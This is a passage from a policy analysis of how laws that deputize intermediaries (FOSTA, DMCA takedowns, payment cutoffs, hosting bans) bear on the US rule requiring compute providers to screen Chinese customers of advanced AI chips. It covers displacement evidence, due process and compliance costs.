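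Prosecutors rarely charged anyone with the new crime FOSTA created. The Government Accountability Office (2021) reported in *Sex Trafficking* that the Justice Department had brought one case under it by March 2021, against the owner of a site called CityXGuide. Prosecutors said the law was still new and that older charges, such as racketeering and money laundering, had worked well. Only one person had sought civil damages under the new provision, and a court had dismissed that case. From 2014 to 2020, the department brought at least 11 cases against people who controlled such platforms, so it could prosecute without FOSTA. It had seized Backpage, the best-known site for sex ads, five days before President Trump signed the law.

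A law can deter crime without many prosecutions, but the threat of prosecution under FOSTA also led lawful services to close, and the law's vague wording made it hard for them to know what was safe. In 2023, a federal appeals court upheld FOSTA and read "promote or facilitate" narrowly, as covering people who aid a crime, but Craigslist had closed its personal ads five years earlier.

FOSTA is the clearest warning here for compute, because its main effects came within days and don't appear in the count of prosecutions. After the remote access rule, a neocloud could stop serving every company with a Chinese shareholder, and officials who counted only license denials and fines wouldn't notice. However, compute providers have more to lose by turning users away than Craigslist did, because their customers pay.

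Suppliers of business software can also face claims over their customers' crimes. In *G.G. v. Salesforce.com* (2023), a federal appeals court let a trafficking victim sue Salesforce for selling software and support to Backpage. The victim alleged that Salesforce had tailored its help to Backpage's needs. A compute provider that designs a cluster for one customer and advises it on training would be closer to Salesforce's alleged position than a provider that rents out standard machines.

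### After *Cox*, no general duty to cut off repeat infringers

To qualify for Section 512's safe harbor, a company must adopt and "reasonably implement" a policy for terminating repeat infringers. In *Cox v. Sony*, decided 9–0, the U.S. Supreme Court made clear that this requirement is only a condition for using a defense, though many companies had treated it as a duty to disconnect customers.

Sony argued that the safe harbors would have no effect if internet providers had no obligation to terminate anyone's service. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court answered that the safe harbors don't create liability, so a company that fails to qualify hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. Justice Thomas wrote that holding Cox liable "merely for failing to terminate Internet service" would go beyond earlier cases (quoted in Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy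 case*, 2026).

In 1984, the Court protected the maker of a video recorder from liability because people could use it lawfully, for example to record a television program and watch it later. In 2005, it held the file-sharing company Grokster liable because Grokster had encouraged copying, partly by marketing its software to former Napster users. The Court treated Cox like the maker of the recorder, though Justice Sotomayor would have left room for other theories of liability, such as aiding and abetting.

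Companies can still be liable for a user's infringement if they profit directly from it and have the right and ability to supervise the user. The lower court rejected that claim against Cox because subscribers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online, and the Supreme Court declined to review that ruling. A compute provider usually charges by the chip-hour, so it earns more from a longer illegal job. The provider could reply that it charges the same rate for lawful jobs and can't see inside them. The remote access rule creates its own duty, so no court needs to settle this question for the rule to apply.

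The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could make some of section 512's requirements mandatory if companies now lose interest in the safe harbor, as Justice Sotomayor expects. A law on compute providers could require them from the start to warn customers and hear their objections.

### The first months of the 48-hour rule

The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request, rather than relying on a safe harbor. Platforms have had to meet this deadline since May 19, 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission can seek more than $50,000 for each violation. A valid request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image and a statement that the person shown didn't consent to its publication.

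The Act protects platforms that remove material in good faith, even if it turns out to be lawful. It provides no counter-notice process for the person who posted the material and sets no specific penalty for a false removal request. These choices make removal the safest response for platforms. Even the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of this abuse, warned before the Act passed that people could easily misuse the removal process.

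Six months is too short for audits like those of copyright notices. The Act also doesn't require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or reject, so outsiders will have trouble estimating its error rate even after several years.

The short deadline makes sense because an intimate image can spread widely in a day. A compute provider needs longer to trace a customer's owners, so a government could require it to acknowledge a warning within two days but allow it several weeks to investigate.

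### Why few users object and few false accusers pay

Users sometimes contest removals, although counter-notices are rare on copyright platforms. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society describes a 2020 French Ministry of Culture survey in which about a third of French internet users had shared other people's audio or video, and 13 percent of those had had an upload blocked. Of those blocked, 58 percent challenged the latest decision, and 56 percent of the challenges succeeded. So about 1.4 percent of all users, or more than 700,000 people, successfully challenged a block.

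The dispute rate for YouTube's automated claims is far lower, but most of those claims leave the video online, whereas the survey covered people whose uploads had been blocked.

A formal counter-notice gives the complainant the user's home address, and someone who posted a short film may reasonably decide that filing one isn't worth the risk.

Removals may also make people more cautious. In Jon Penney's survey, 75 percent said receiving a notice would make them less likely to write about certain subjects. Actual behavior may change less. A study of nearly 10,000 Twitter accounts, also described by the Stanford center, found that users posted 3.2 percent fewer tweets after a copyright notice. A research group whose provider had once suspended it might similarly avoid large experiments, even after proving they were lawful.

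People who send false complaints rarely face consequences, partly because section 512 makes them liable only for knowing misstatements. In *Lenz v. Universal Music*, a mother sued in 2007 over a complaint about a 29-second video of her toddler dancing to a Prince song, and the case settled in 2018.

Winning may not bring much money either. In *Automattic v. Steiner* (2015), a student journalist had lost a blog post after a man he interviewed made a false complaint about it. The man never appeared in court, and the court awarded about $25,000 to the journalist and the blog's host. Nearly $22,300 of that was for legal fees, and only $960 was for the journalist's lost time.

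The Digital Services Act has a quicker remedy, which requires platforms to temporarily stop processing notices from anyone who frequently sends clearly unfounded ones. This could prevent a lot of abuse when one person sends most of the bad complaints, as in Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren's Israeli study. Of the genuine copyright requests in that study, at least 88 percent identified clear infringement and only 5 percent targeted material that was probably lawful.

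For compute, a regulator could apply such a ban across all providers, but it wouldn't deter a rival who needs to lie only once.

### Testing the remote access rule

These laws suggest six features to look for in a rule that deputizes compute providers: a clear knowledge standard, protection for good-faith checks, notice to the customer, an appeal, a penalty for false reports and a public record. The US remote access rule adds to older export law, which supplies some of these features.

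The knowledge standard is stricter than the one for web hosts, but it offers some protection. Morrison Foerster explains that the license requirement depends on what the exporter or data center knows at the time of the transaction. If a customer's forged papers would have fooled any careful provider, the provider probably lacked the required knowledge. But a provider that keeps investigating may find evidence that officials could later use against it.

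That makes *protection for good-faith checks* especially important. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's penalty guidelines, a good compliance program and voluntary disclosure are reasons for a smaller fine. This is much weaker than a safe harbor, because a provider can't be sure in advance that its checks will be judged good enough. US banks have stronger protection in one respect, because customers can't sue them for filing suspicious-activity reports.

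The Bureau gave data centers some temporary reassurance in May 2026. After reminding exporters that they needed licenses to supply advanced chips to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries, even for use elsewhere, it added that "bona fide" data center operators who otherwise followed export law didn't have to stop using chips they already had (Bureau of Industry and Security (2026)). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) points out that this applied only "until further notice". Officials may end the exemption at any time, so a data center can't plan a five-year contract around it, whereas a host under section 512 has a list of steps to follow.

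Export law gives license applicants fairly good *notice* and *appeal* rights. Before denying a license, the Bureau normally tells the applicant why, as far as national security allows, and gives it 20 days to respond. Someone directly harmed by the Bureau's decision can ask the Under Secretary of Commerce to reconsider, although Congress has barred most ordinary court review. A company on the Entity List can also ask to be removed.

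These procedures don't help a customer whose provider never applies for a license. A simple improvement would be to let the customer ask the Bureau whether it counts as Chinese under the rule, and then give the answer to any provider.

Export law punishes some false reports. Lying to the Bureau is a crime, so a company that falsely tells it that a rival has a Chinese owner risks prosecution. If the company tells the same lie privately to the rival's provider, the rival would usually have to bring its own lawsuit, and would first have to find out who had spoken to the provider.

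The *public record* is the weakest part. US law generally keeps license applications confidential, which protects trade secrets but prevents outsiders from auditing individual decisions as Urban and colleagues audited takedown notices. The Bureau could still publish statistics, such as how many applications it receives, how long they take and how many it denies, but these would not include customers whom providers turned away on their own.

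Van Hoboken and Keller describe another approach, which they call public due process. Courts or officials decide whether content is illegal, and the platform is immune until it learns of their decision. For compute, the provider would report who rents its chips, and the Bureau would decide who needs a license. Providers would have much less reason to turn away doubtful customers. But the government would need enough staff to answer quickly, and a violator could keep computing while it waited for a decision.

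### When explanations could help an adversary

Notice and appeals could be dangerous when the customer is a front for a foreign military. If a provider explains that it found a suspicious shareholder, the front company can replace that shareholder and apply elsewhere. If the government's evidence came from a spy or an intercepted message, revealing it could expose the source. Even a public list of refusals might help an adversary learn which disguises work. Banks can't tell customers about suspicious-activity reports for the same reasons.

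An appeal also takes time. A web host that restores a pirated film after a mistaken counter-notice can remove it again, but if a military group finishes training a model during an appeal, the group will still have the model after the provider cuts off its access to chips.

These objections are strong, but they mostly concern what the customer learns and whether it keeps access during the appeal. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, had bought wind farm projects near a US Navy site in Oregon, and President Obama ordered it to sell them. A federal appeals court held that Ralls had a right to see and respond to the unclassified evidence, but that the government could keep the classified evidence secret. Ralls had property in the United States, so a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia might not have the same constitutional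 right, but Congress could give it a similar procedure.

A compute provider could pause a suspicious job, save its progress and tell the customer it had failed an ownership check. The customer could then send documents without learning what had raised the suspicion. An official with access to classified evidence could review difficult cases. This process would still give a front company some useful information, and a lawful startup would be arguing against evidence it couldn't see.

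Most mistakes probably wouldn't involve secrets. If a provider confused two companies with similar names, or relied on a register that still listed a former owner, an explanation would reveal nothing an adversary couldn't already find out.

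## Before-and-after studies and case reports on where excluded users go

A compute provider can turn away every forbidden customer and still achieve little if those customers get the same service elsewhere. Displacement happens when blocked users move to another provider, place or method. Suppose providers refuse ten customers that each rented 1,000 chips, and six of those customers then rent just as many from a company with looser checks. The refusals have kept 4,000 chips from forbidden use, but the count in the providers' own records is 10,000. Finding the true figure requires tracking the customers after they leave.

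Researchers have done this, with varying success, for film pirates, fraudsters, sellers of counterfeit goods and criminals who rent servers.

### Blocking one piracy site or many

Between 2012 and 2014, British courts ordered the country's six largest internet providers to block piracy sites in three waves. The first wave covered only The Pirate Bay, then the most popular piracy site. The second added 19 sites and the third another 53. The blocks didn't take any content offline, so users could still find the same films on other sites or reach the blocked ones through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country.

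The blocks reached about 98 percent of the market at once, which left no unaffected group for comparison. So *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had barely used them. If the blocks changed behavior, the heavy users should have changed more. The researchers had browsing records for 24,620 people in the third wave, but only averages for ten groups of users for the first two waves.

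| | 1 site (2012) | 19 sites (2013) | 53 sites (2014) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to the blocked sites | Fell 80–95% | Fell 80–90% | Fell 88% |
| Visits to other piracy sites | Rose at sites for sharing files between users | Fell at sites that store films, but not at file-sharing sites | Fell |
| Use of VPNs | Rose | Rose | No clear change |
| Affected users' visits to paid streaming sites | No lasting change | Rose 8% | Rose 7–12% |

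The increase in paid streaming was small in absolute terms. In 2014, it amounted to about one extra visit per affected person every four to six months.

Danaher and colleagues think the number of blocked sites mattered because finding a new one takes effort. Someone who lost only The Pirate Bay probably knew another site already, but someone who lost 20 sites had to search for an unfamiliar one that worked and wasn't full of malware, when using Netflix was easier. Fear of the law is a less likely explanation, because frightened users should also have avoided the file-sharing sites in 2013, and they didn't.

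The 2012 figures are less discouraging than they look in the table. The heaviest users' monthly visits to The Pirate Bay fell from 231 to 12, while their visits to other file-sharing sites rose only from 80 to 103. Even a single block may therefore have reduced piracy somewhat. But one visit can produce many downloads, and people who are unusually active in one period are often less active in the next, even without a block.

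Danaher and colleagues followed users for only three months after each wave, so the effect may have faded as people discovered new sites. They make no claim about how much the 2014 blocks reduced piracy elsewhere, because heavy users' visits to unblocked sites were already falling. The film industry's trade association helps fund their research center. Danaher told the news site TorrentFreak, in *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*, that the center guarantees the right to publish regardless of the results.

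Shutdowns in other countries fit the same pattern. Danaher and colleagues cite research finding that digital revenue from Hollywood films rose by 6.5 to 8.5 percent after the closure of Megaupload, which stored the pirated files itself. The German site Kino.to only linked to files stored elsewhere. Its closure did not increase legal viewing, and new linking sites replaced it.

A refusal by one compute provider is like the block on The Pirate Bay, especially for a customer that already has accounts with several others. British viewers had a cheap, legal alternative in services like Netflix. A Chinese developer that loses its chips can apply for a license or shrink its project to fit under the legal limit, but both are harder than subscribing to Netflix, so it has more reason to look for another way to get computing power.

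### Why fake bank sites disappeared faster than child abuse images

Moore and Clayton (2008), in *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down*, found that phishing sites, which imitate a bank or shop to steal passwords, stayed online for much less time than sites with images of child sexual abuse. At the time, such images were illegal in almost every country, while no law anywhere set out a procedure for removing phishing sites and courts rarely got involved.

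| Type of site | Who was trying to remove it | Sites | Average time online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing on free web hosts, known to the imitated company | The company | 240 | 4.3 hours |
| Phishing on free web hosts, unknown to the company | Nobody in particular | 155 | 4.8 days |
| Phishing on networks that constantly change address | Banks | 314 | 4 days |
| Fake escrow agents, which steal buyers' payments | Volunteers | 696 | 9 days |
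| Fake employers that recruit people to launder money | Volunteers, as a low priority | 67 | 13 days |
| Child sexual abuse images | Hotlines and police | 2,585 | 30 days |
| Illegal pharmacies on networks that constantly change address | Apparently nobody | 82 | 57 days |

The first two rows give the most informative comparison because both cover attacks on the same two brands, on the same kind of host. The sites the company knew about disappeared about 27 times as fast as the ones it missed. The missed sites weren't a random sample, and some may have had slower hosts. But the pharmacies show a similar gap, since they used the same kind of evasive network as some of the phishing sites and lasted 14 times as long.

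The banks lost money every hour a fake site was up, and they wrote to hosts in any country. Reports of child abuse images went through national hotlines and police forces, which work within national borders and may want to collect evidence before a site disappears. Britain's hotline, the Internet Watch Foundation, told Moore and Clayton that it would be "treading on other people's toes" if it contacted foreign hosts. British hosts reportedly removed the images within 48 hours, and only 0.2 percent of the known sites were still hosted in Britain. That is a success for Britain, but the images that had moved abroad stayed online for weeks.

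Removal often didn't last, either. Within 24 weeks, images reappeared on 41 percent of the abuse sites, and criminals broke back into 22 percent of the hacked computers that had hosted phishing pages.

A motivated complainant also tends to solve only its own problem. In October 2007, money launderers imitated a real firm, Draper Investment, on seven websites, and all seven were gone within 62 hours. Eight days later, the same design reappeared under an invented company's name, Cronos Investment. This time no real firm had a reputation to protect, and the new sites lasted an average of nine days. The laundering hurt banks, but none pursued the recruiters behind the sites, since a competitor might have gotten the benefit.

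Moore and Clayton conclude that motive matters much more than the law. A newer experiment, *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), suggests that they overstated this. Researchers posted AI-generated nude images of invented people on the social network X, then reported some as copyright violations and others under X's own rules against nonconsensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright, while the nudity reports were far less successful. The complainants and the type of image were the same, so the difference probably came from the legal threat behind a copyright notice.

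For compute, the complainant would have to be persistent and able to act across borders. The Commerce Department has the legal power but, like the police, has to work through foreign governments. A law-abiding provider that loses a big contract to a laxer rival might be more persistent, though it would have a reason to exaggerate.

### Cutting off payments to counterfeiters

Spam for fake Viagra or pirated software is profitable only if buyers can pay. At one large online pharmacy, more than 95 percent of revenue came from customers who paid by credit card. An earlier study had found that three banks handled payments for over 95 percent of the spam it examined. Makers of brand-name goods realized that these banks were easier to stop than the spammers. They bought counterfeits of their own products, traced the payment to the seller's bank and complained to the card networks, which could fine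 the bank.

In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) measured the results by trying to buy the goods. Over two years, they placed 676 orders with 40 sales organizations, and 429 of the orders went through. They then compared 48 seller accounts that had stopped working after a complaint with 185 that had stopped without a known complaint.

| The researchers' next order from the same seller | After a complaint | No known complaint |
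|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 10% | 36% |
| Went through a different bank | 69% | 45% |
| Never succeeded | 21% | 18% |

In nearly every case, the account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint. But most sellers found another bank, and the last row shows little sign that complaints drove more of them out of business.

The researchers could never buy again from 38 percent of software sellers after a complaint, compared with 18 percent without one. For drug sellers, the figures were 13 and 18 percent. The samples were small, with only 16 software accounts receiving complaints. But messages from the sellers also suggest that the software trade collapsed in late 2011. One organization told its advertisers that it was closing until it could find another bank, and an underground forum participant wrote that all such programs had closed.

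McCoy and colleagues credit the software sellers' collapse to a large software maker that complained about every seller and then about each new account. Drug companies complained less thoroughly. Luck may explain part of the collapse, because one of the four banks the software sellers relied on was caught up in a Baltic banking crisis the same month.

Losing a bank account hurts a seller much more than losing a web address. A seller can replace a web address within minutes for a few dollars, but opening a new bank account can take weeks. The old bank may also keep the money it was holding to cover refunds, sometimes more than $1 million.

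The surviving sellers adapted, usually in ways that hurt their business. Two software sellers kept their accounts by dropping the products of the company that had complained, since only a brand's owner could complain about that brand. Many drug sellers began to disguise what they sold, so the share of payments labeled correctly fell from about 90 percent in 2010 to roughly 30 percent. Others demanded identity documents from buyers to weed out investigators, which also drove away real buyers. One advertiser reported that only about a tenth of orders were going through. According to McCoy (2016), some payment companies by then specialized in serving counterfeiters whom ordinary banks had dropped.

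Lawful businesses were probably harmed too. Visa classified all online pharmacies as high risk, and a bank needed $100 million in equity capital to take on new ones. The study didn't count how many lawful pharmacies lost a bank or never found one.

Customers don't always follow a seller to a new payment method. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017), in *Undermining Cybercrime*, examined the leaked records of vDOS, a service that people paid to knock websites offline. After researchers and police disrupted its access to PayPal, vDOS turned to Bitcoin, but customers who had paid by ordinary means were unlikely to switch. Many of them were presumably casual users who gave up when paying became inconvenient, whereas a company planning to spend millions on chips won't give up so easily.

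### A criminal host that rented from 394 ordinary ones

Criminals also need servers, and MaxiDed, a company registered in Dominica, openly advertised ones on which customers could send spam or sell counterfeit drugs. Dutch and Thai police shut it down in May 2018 and seized its records. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) uses those records to reconstruct more than seven years of its business.

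MaxiDed had no network of its own. Fourteen independent merchants rented servers from legitimate hosting companies and offered them through its website, and MaxiDed took a fee. The servers came from 394 hosts, each of which saw only a small part of the business. Public records named anyone other than the original host for just 24 percent of the servers the researchers sampled, and none of the records named MaxiDed.

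The hosts noticed some of the abuse and cut off between 15 and 23 percent of the servers before the rental period ended, depending on how risky the permitted activity was. This barely troubled the customers, who rented for short periods and treated the servers as disposable. In the riskiest category, a customer who lost a server typically lost six days of use, worth about $34 at the median price of $174 a month.

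Customers had bought only about 20 percent of the server packages that allowed abuse, so supply wasn't a constraint. These packages cost 40 to 54 percent more than similar ones that didn't allow it. If exclusion had made servers scarce, the markup would probably have been higher.

The study has no comparison group, so it can't show how MaxiDed would have fared if hosts had been stricter or laxer. It does show that the business was vulnerable, because two merchants supplied 89 percent of the packages that allowed abuse, and MaxiDed earned only about $280,000 over the whole period, before paying its staff. Noroozian and colleagues suggest that even slightly higher costs might have made it unsustainable. But its owners also ran a file-sharing service on servers rented through MaxiDed, and that service made about $4.4 million, so they could have afforded to run MaxiDed at a loss. A government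 could likewise run a front company at a loss to get chips for its military.

Closing MaxiDed left other suppliers in the market. Fourteen months later, Krebs on Security's *Meet the World's Biggest 'Bulletproof' Hoster* (2019) profiled a competitor that had been in business for at least a decade. The closure also affected the approximately one-third of MaxiDed's paying customers who had never bought a package that allowed abuse, some of them ordinary businesses.

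A reseller of AI chips could hide its customers in much the same way, by renting modest amounts from many data centers. This would be harder for a large training run, which works best on chips that are close together. The reseller's customers would also have more to lose. A customer that had prepaid for 1,000 chips at $2 an hour each would lose $288,000, plus any unsaved work, if the provider cut it off six days early.

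### When exclusion reduces the harm

Exclusion worked best where users had few substitutes, so three banks were a much better target than 394 web hosts. The market for large clusters of advanced AI chips is closer to the bank case, since few companies can build them and most of those companies depend on the same chip designers. For a customer that needs only 200 chips, the market is more like web hosting, with many small, interchangeable providers.

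Companies also have to act at about the same time. The British blocks affected legal viewing only when they covered many sites at once, and the software maker succeeded by pursuing every seller at once. The remote access rule has this advantage because its limit on serving Chinese companies applies to data centers worldwide that receive controlled chips. A single provider that adopted the same policy voluntarily would mostly send its customers to competitors.

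Someone must also keep filing complaints, because counterfeiters reopened their accounts within weeks and phishing sites came back on computers that nobody had repaired. A government that checks a data center only once, when it approves a chip shipment, will miss a customer that arrives a year later.

These conditions may not hold for long, because chips become more common and companies that specialize in evasion appear, as they did in payments. A rule that works at first may need new targets by its third year.

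### Chinese companies and rented chips in Southeast Asia

The restrictions on selling chips to China have already shifted some demand from buying chips to renting them. In 2025, The Wall Street Journal described four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives and used the data to train AI models on about 300 rented servers. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be about 2,400 chips, three times the limit in the new rule. Their employer had rented the servers through a subsidiary in Singapore. When chip sellers tightened their checks there, the Malaysian data center asked the employer to rent through a Malaysian company instead. The data center was helping a valuable customer avoid scrutiny, as the economic model would predict.

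The Financial Times reported the same year that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the Chinese companies training models in Southeast Asia. It said such training had increased since April 2025, when the United States restricted sales to China of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip. Both newspapers relied largely on unnamed sources and couldn't count the chips involved. The timing suggests displacement, but Chinese companies might have expanded abroad anyway. Renting computing power abroad was generally lawful at the time.

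CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick considers five countries diversion risks: Brazil and four in Southeast Asia. Smugglers can get around a list of five countries by routing chips through a sixth, just as users can get around a block on one website by going to another. The list also delays honest buyers in all five countries. A hospital in São Paulo may have to wait for a license, while one in Buenos Aires doesn't face the same requirement.

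### The allegations against Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a data center company based in Singapore, has been one of Nvidia's largest customers in the region. In October 2025, The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies get around the chip restrictions. The company said it followed the law, including US export controls. Nvidia said its own inquiry had found no reason to believe anyone had diverted the chips.

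The case grew in November 2026. CyberScoop reports that US policymakers are examining whether Alice Huang of Megaspeed is a Chinese government asset. It also cites reports that she helped broker $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. These are allegations, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disputes that she is a Chinese asset.

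Jensen Huang resigned that month after reports about his personal conduct, including his relationship with her, and returned less than two weeks later. The remote access rule came out days after he resigned, and Dille (2026) calls it the first policy response to the scandal in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*. The scandal may have affected the timing, but officials are unlikely to have written the 132-page rule in a few days.

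At a Senate hearing on December 3, Huang said he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that he said Nvidia had complied with export controls. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia. Lawmakers indicated their own investigation would continue.

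The allegations involve two problems. If Megaspeed's chips stayed in its data centers and Chinese companies used them remotely, better customer checks could have revealed it, though much of that business may have been legal before November 2026. If somebody shipped the chips to China, customer checks wouldn't have helped, because none of Megaspeed's customers would have been using the missing chips. Officials would have had to inspect the data centers and count the machines.

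Reports also disagree about whether Megaspeed is a Chinese company. CyberScoop calls it one, although it is based in Singapore. If Megaspeed wanted to rent chips from another provider, that provider would have to decide whether it is Chinese.

### Measuring what the new rule does

Nobody can yet tell whether the remote access rule has reduced Chinese companies' use of advanced chips or just moved it elsewhere. The rule has been in force for less than three weeks, and data centers with existing Chinese customers still have time to obtain a license.

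Researchers could later use the British study's design, grouping data centers by how many of their chips they had rented to Chinese companies before the rule and checking whether the most dependent ones changed more. They should also look at where displaced customers might go, such as providers that rent out amounts just under the limit. A sudden increase in those rentals would suggest that customers had split their projects, although some might have shrunk them to comply.

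A before-and-after study requires records from before the rule took effect. Providers have these records in their billing systems but have little reason to share them. The Bureau of Industry and Security could ask for them as part of each license application and let independent researchers study them in confidence.

### What a duty on compute providers leaves out

Developers that own their data centers have no outside compute provider to police them. Similarly, extremist groups banned from social networks can run their own websites. ADL's *Bad Gateway* explains that this may be worthwhile because the companies that keep websites running can be more reluctant to exclude them than social networks are. A developer with its own data center still depends on suppliers of chips, electricity and network connections, but an electricity company would be a poor substitute for a cloud provider because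 it knows far less about AI.

As renting chips becomes harder, Chinese developers may find owning them more attractive. Some of the computing that leaves Malaysia could move to China and run on licensed chips such as Nvidia's H200, in which case officials would at least know about the sale. If it moves to smuggled chips, officials would know less than before, and nobody could switch the chips off. A government that restricts renting without stopping smuggling could therefore have less control over the most determined customers.

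Foreign providers are a partial gap in the rule because it relies on their need for new American chips. A provider that already has enough chips and does no business in the United States has less to lose by ignoring the rule. But its chips will age, and customers that want the fastest training will eventually leave for providers with newer ones.

Chips made outside US control are the hardest gap to close. China is building its own AI chip industry, and a provider that rents out Chinese chips in China can ignore the American rule. In Britain, some blocked pirates started paying for legal streaming services, as the film companies wanted. But a Chinese developer that loses access to Nvidia chips may become a customer of a Chinese chipmaker, and its money would help that company catch up.

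## Interviews and cost estimates on who pays for enforcement

Section 512 applies both to web hosts that get 20 complaints a year and to those that get a million a month. An employee can read each of the 20 between other tasks, but a host that gets a million a month has to buy or build software. To learn how companies cope, Urban and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 29 internet companies and six major senders of takedown notices. They also audited requests to Google.

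The researchers started with the 100 most visited websites in the United States and asked respondents to suggest others. Fifteen of the 29 companies had fewer than 100 employees, and eight had 500 or more. Nearly all of them insisted on anonymity, partly because they feared lawsuits. The researchers didn't interview users who had lost material, and some companies refused to take part, so we can't tell from the answers how common each practice is. Google helped fund the project, and every host has an interest in keeping the safe harbor. But most respondents said things that didn't fit their own side's public arguments, so they probably weren't just lobbying.

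### Companies that read complaints and companies that can't

Urban and colleagues sorted the companies into three groups:

- "DMCA Classic" companies get dozens or hundreds of notices a year and have people read them. Most of the respondents were in this group.
- "DMCA Auto" companies get tens of thousands or even millions, and approve most of them with little or no human review.
- "DMCA Plus" companies do more than the law requires, for example by filtering uploads or letting trusted copyright owners remove material themselves.

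Most companies had one to three full-time positions for reviewing notices, and the largest team had 30. Nine of the 29 companies received fewer than 100 notices in 2013. But the workload can grow quickly. One company went from fewer than ten notices a month around 2009 to more than a million requests a month a few years later.

Companies that receive few takedown requests are freer to reject them. In 2014, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, rejected 76 percent of the 21 requests it received, and Reddit rejected 62 percent of 176. Google granted nearly all of the requests it received around that time. Wikimedia and Reddit may have received worse requests, but they also had time to read them. At one company with a more automated system, senior staff met every two weeks to decide whether to "bet the company" by leaving wrongly targeted material online.

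The smaller companies worried less about their current costs than about having to match large companies. Some thought they had escaped floods of automated notices only because they had "flown under the radar". They feared that a law meant to settle the fight between big platforms and big copyright owners would force them to buy filters they didn't need. Several also worried that if large companies kept filtering voluntarily, filtering might eventually become a condition of the safe harbor.

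Neoclouds have reason to fear the same thing. The remote access rule requires "robust due diligence", and what counts as robust may depend on what the largest clouds do. If they hire investigators and subscribe to several ownership databases, officials might consider a neocloud careless for relying on documents and phone calls, even if it has only 40 customers and knows them all well. Adjusting the required checks to the provider's size would reduce that risk.

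Copyright owners also bear part of the burden of enforcement, because they have to find the infringing copies. Of the 20 biggest senders of takedown requests to Google's search engine in 2015, 13 were specialist companies that send notices for others. Individuals do the work themselves. The composer Maria Schneider told Congress in 2014 that she spent "countless hours" trying to get her music taken down. Compute providers, by contrast, bear the cost of their own searches.

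### What filters cost and whether they discourage new companies

Google said in 2018 that it had spent more than $100 million on Content ID. The music site SoundCloud spent over €5 million on its own filter and needed seven full-time employees to maintain it, according to *The Limits of Filtering* (Engstrom and Feamster, 2017), which the startup advocacy group Engine published. A small host can license a filter instead, but it pays the fee even if the filter finds almost nothing. Google's $100 million comes to only four cents a claim when spread over the 2.5 billion claims that Content ID made in 2025 alone. Many of the companies interviewed thought such costs gave large incumbents an advantage.

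Workload classification should be cheaper to set up because AI chips already report most of the necessary readings. The main cost would be following up on alarms. The earlier example had one false alarm every three or four days. If each took one working day to resolve, they would take up about half of one employee's year. A neocloud could afford this if someone else had developed and tested the classifier.

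Investors say that liability for users' conduct discourages them from investing. In a 2011 survey by the consulting firm Booz & Company, more than 70 percent of angel investors, who put their own money into young companies, said that tougher copyright rules would deter them from funding sites that host users' uploads. Google paid for the survey, and the investors risked nothing by saying this.

In 2008, a US appeals court ruled that the cable company Cablevision could store television recordings for its customers without directly infringing copyright. Josh Lerner, an economist at Harvard Business School, compared venture capital investment in American and European cloud companies before and after the ruling. He estimated that it brought American companies an extra $728 million to $1.3 billion within two and a half years. A trade association for technology companies commissioned the study.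 The American cloud industry was also growing fast for other reasons, and a comparison with Europe can't fully account for them.

The EU's 2018 privacy law is a larger test of how compliance duties affect small companies. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and found that about a third of the available apps disappeared after the law took effect and that the number of new ones fell by half. But one person can write an app in their spare time, while a data center can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so a few hundred thousand dollars of paperwork is unlikely to stop anyone from building one. Neoclouds are deterred more by uncertainty about whether they will still be able to buy chips.

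### The cost of the 2024 proposal

When the Commerce Department proposed identity checks for foreign cloud customers in 2024, it asked companies what the checks would cost. Providers already had some of the information, such as names and payment details, in their billing records. For large training runs, they would also have had to report the expected computing power, the start and end dates, facts about the model, and the customer's security practices and past breaches. Allison and Triolo (2024), two consultants who follow technology policy, expected providers to rely on customers for much of this in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*. Customers would therefore have done much of the work, and the government would have received unverified answers.

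The reporting duty covered only foreign customers, but a provider can't tell who is foreign without asking, so American customers would probably have had to answer some questions too. The proposal also covered resellers, so a large cloud provider would have had to depend on smaller companies to identify customers it never dealt with.

Industry opposition stalled an earlier version of the identity checks at the start of the Biden administration. In 2024, a group of French AI experts warned President Macron that the reporting plans threatened privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance" by slowing AI development elsewhere. Allison and Triolo thought Japan and other European countries probably shared some of these concerns. They also expected the training reports to affect only a handful of foreign companies at first.

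Losing foreign business could cost the large cloud providers far more than the checks would. Amazon, Microsoft and Google then had about two-thirds of a $180 billion market. Losing 1 percent of those sales to distrust of the reporting rules would have cost them about $1.2 billion a year.

### Early reactions to the remote access rule

Companies can still comment on the remote access rule, but the Bureau of Industry and Security lets them remove confidential business information from the public version of their comments. Outsiders may therefore never see the best cost figures.

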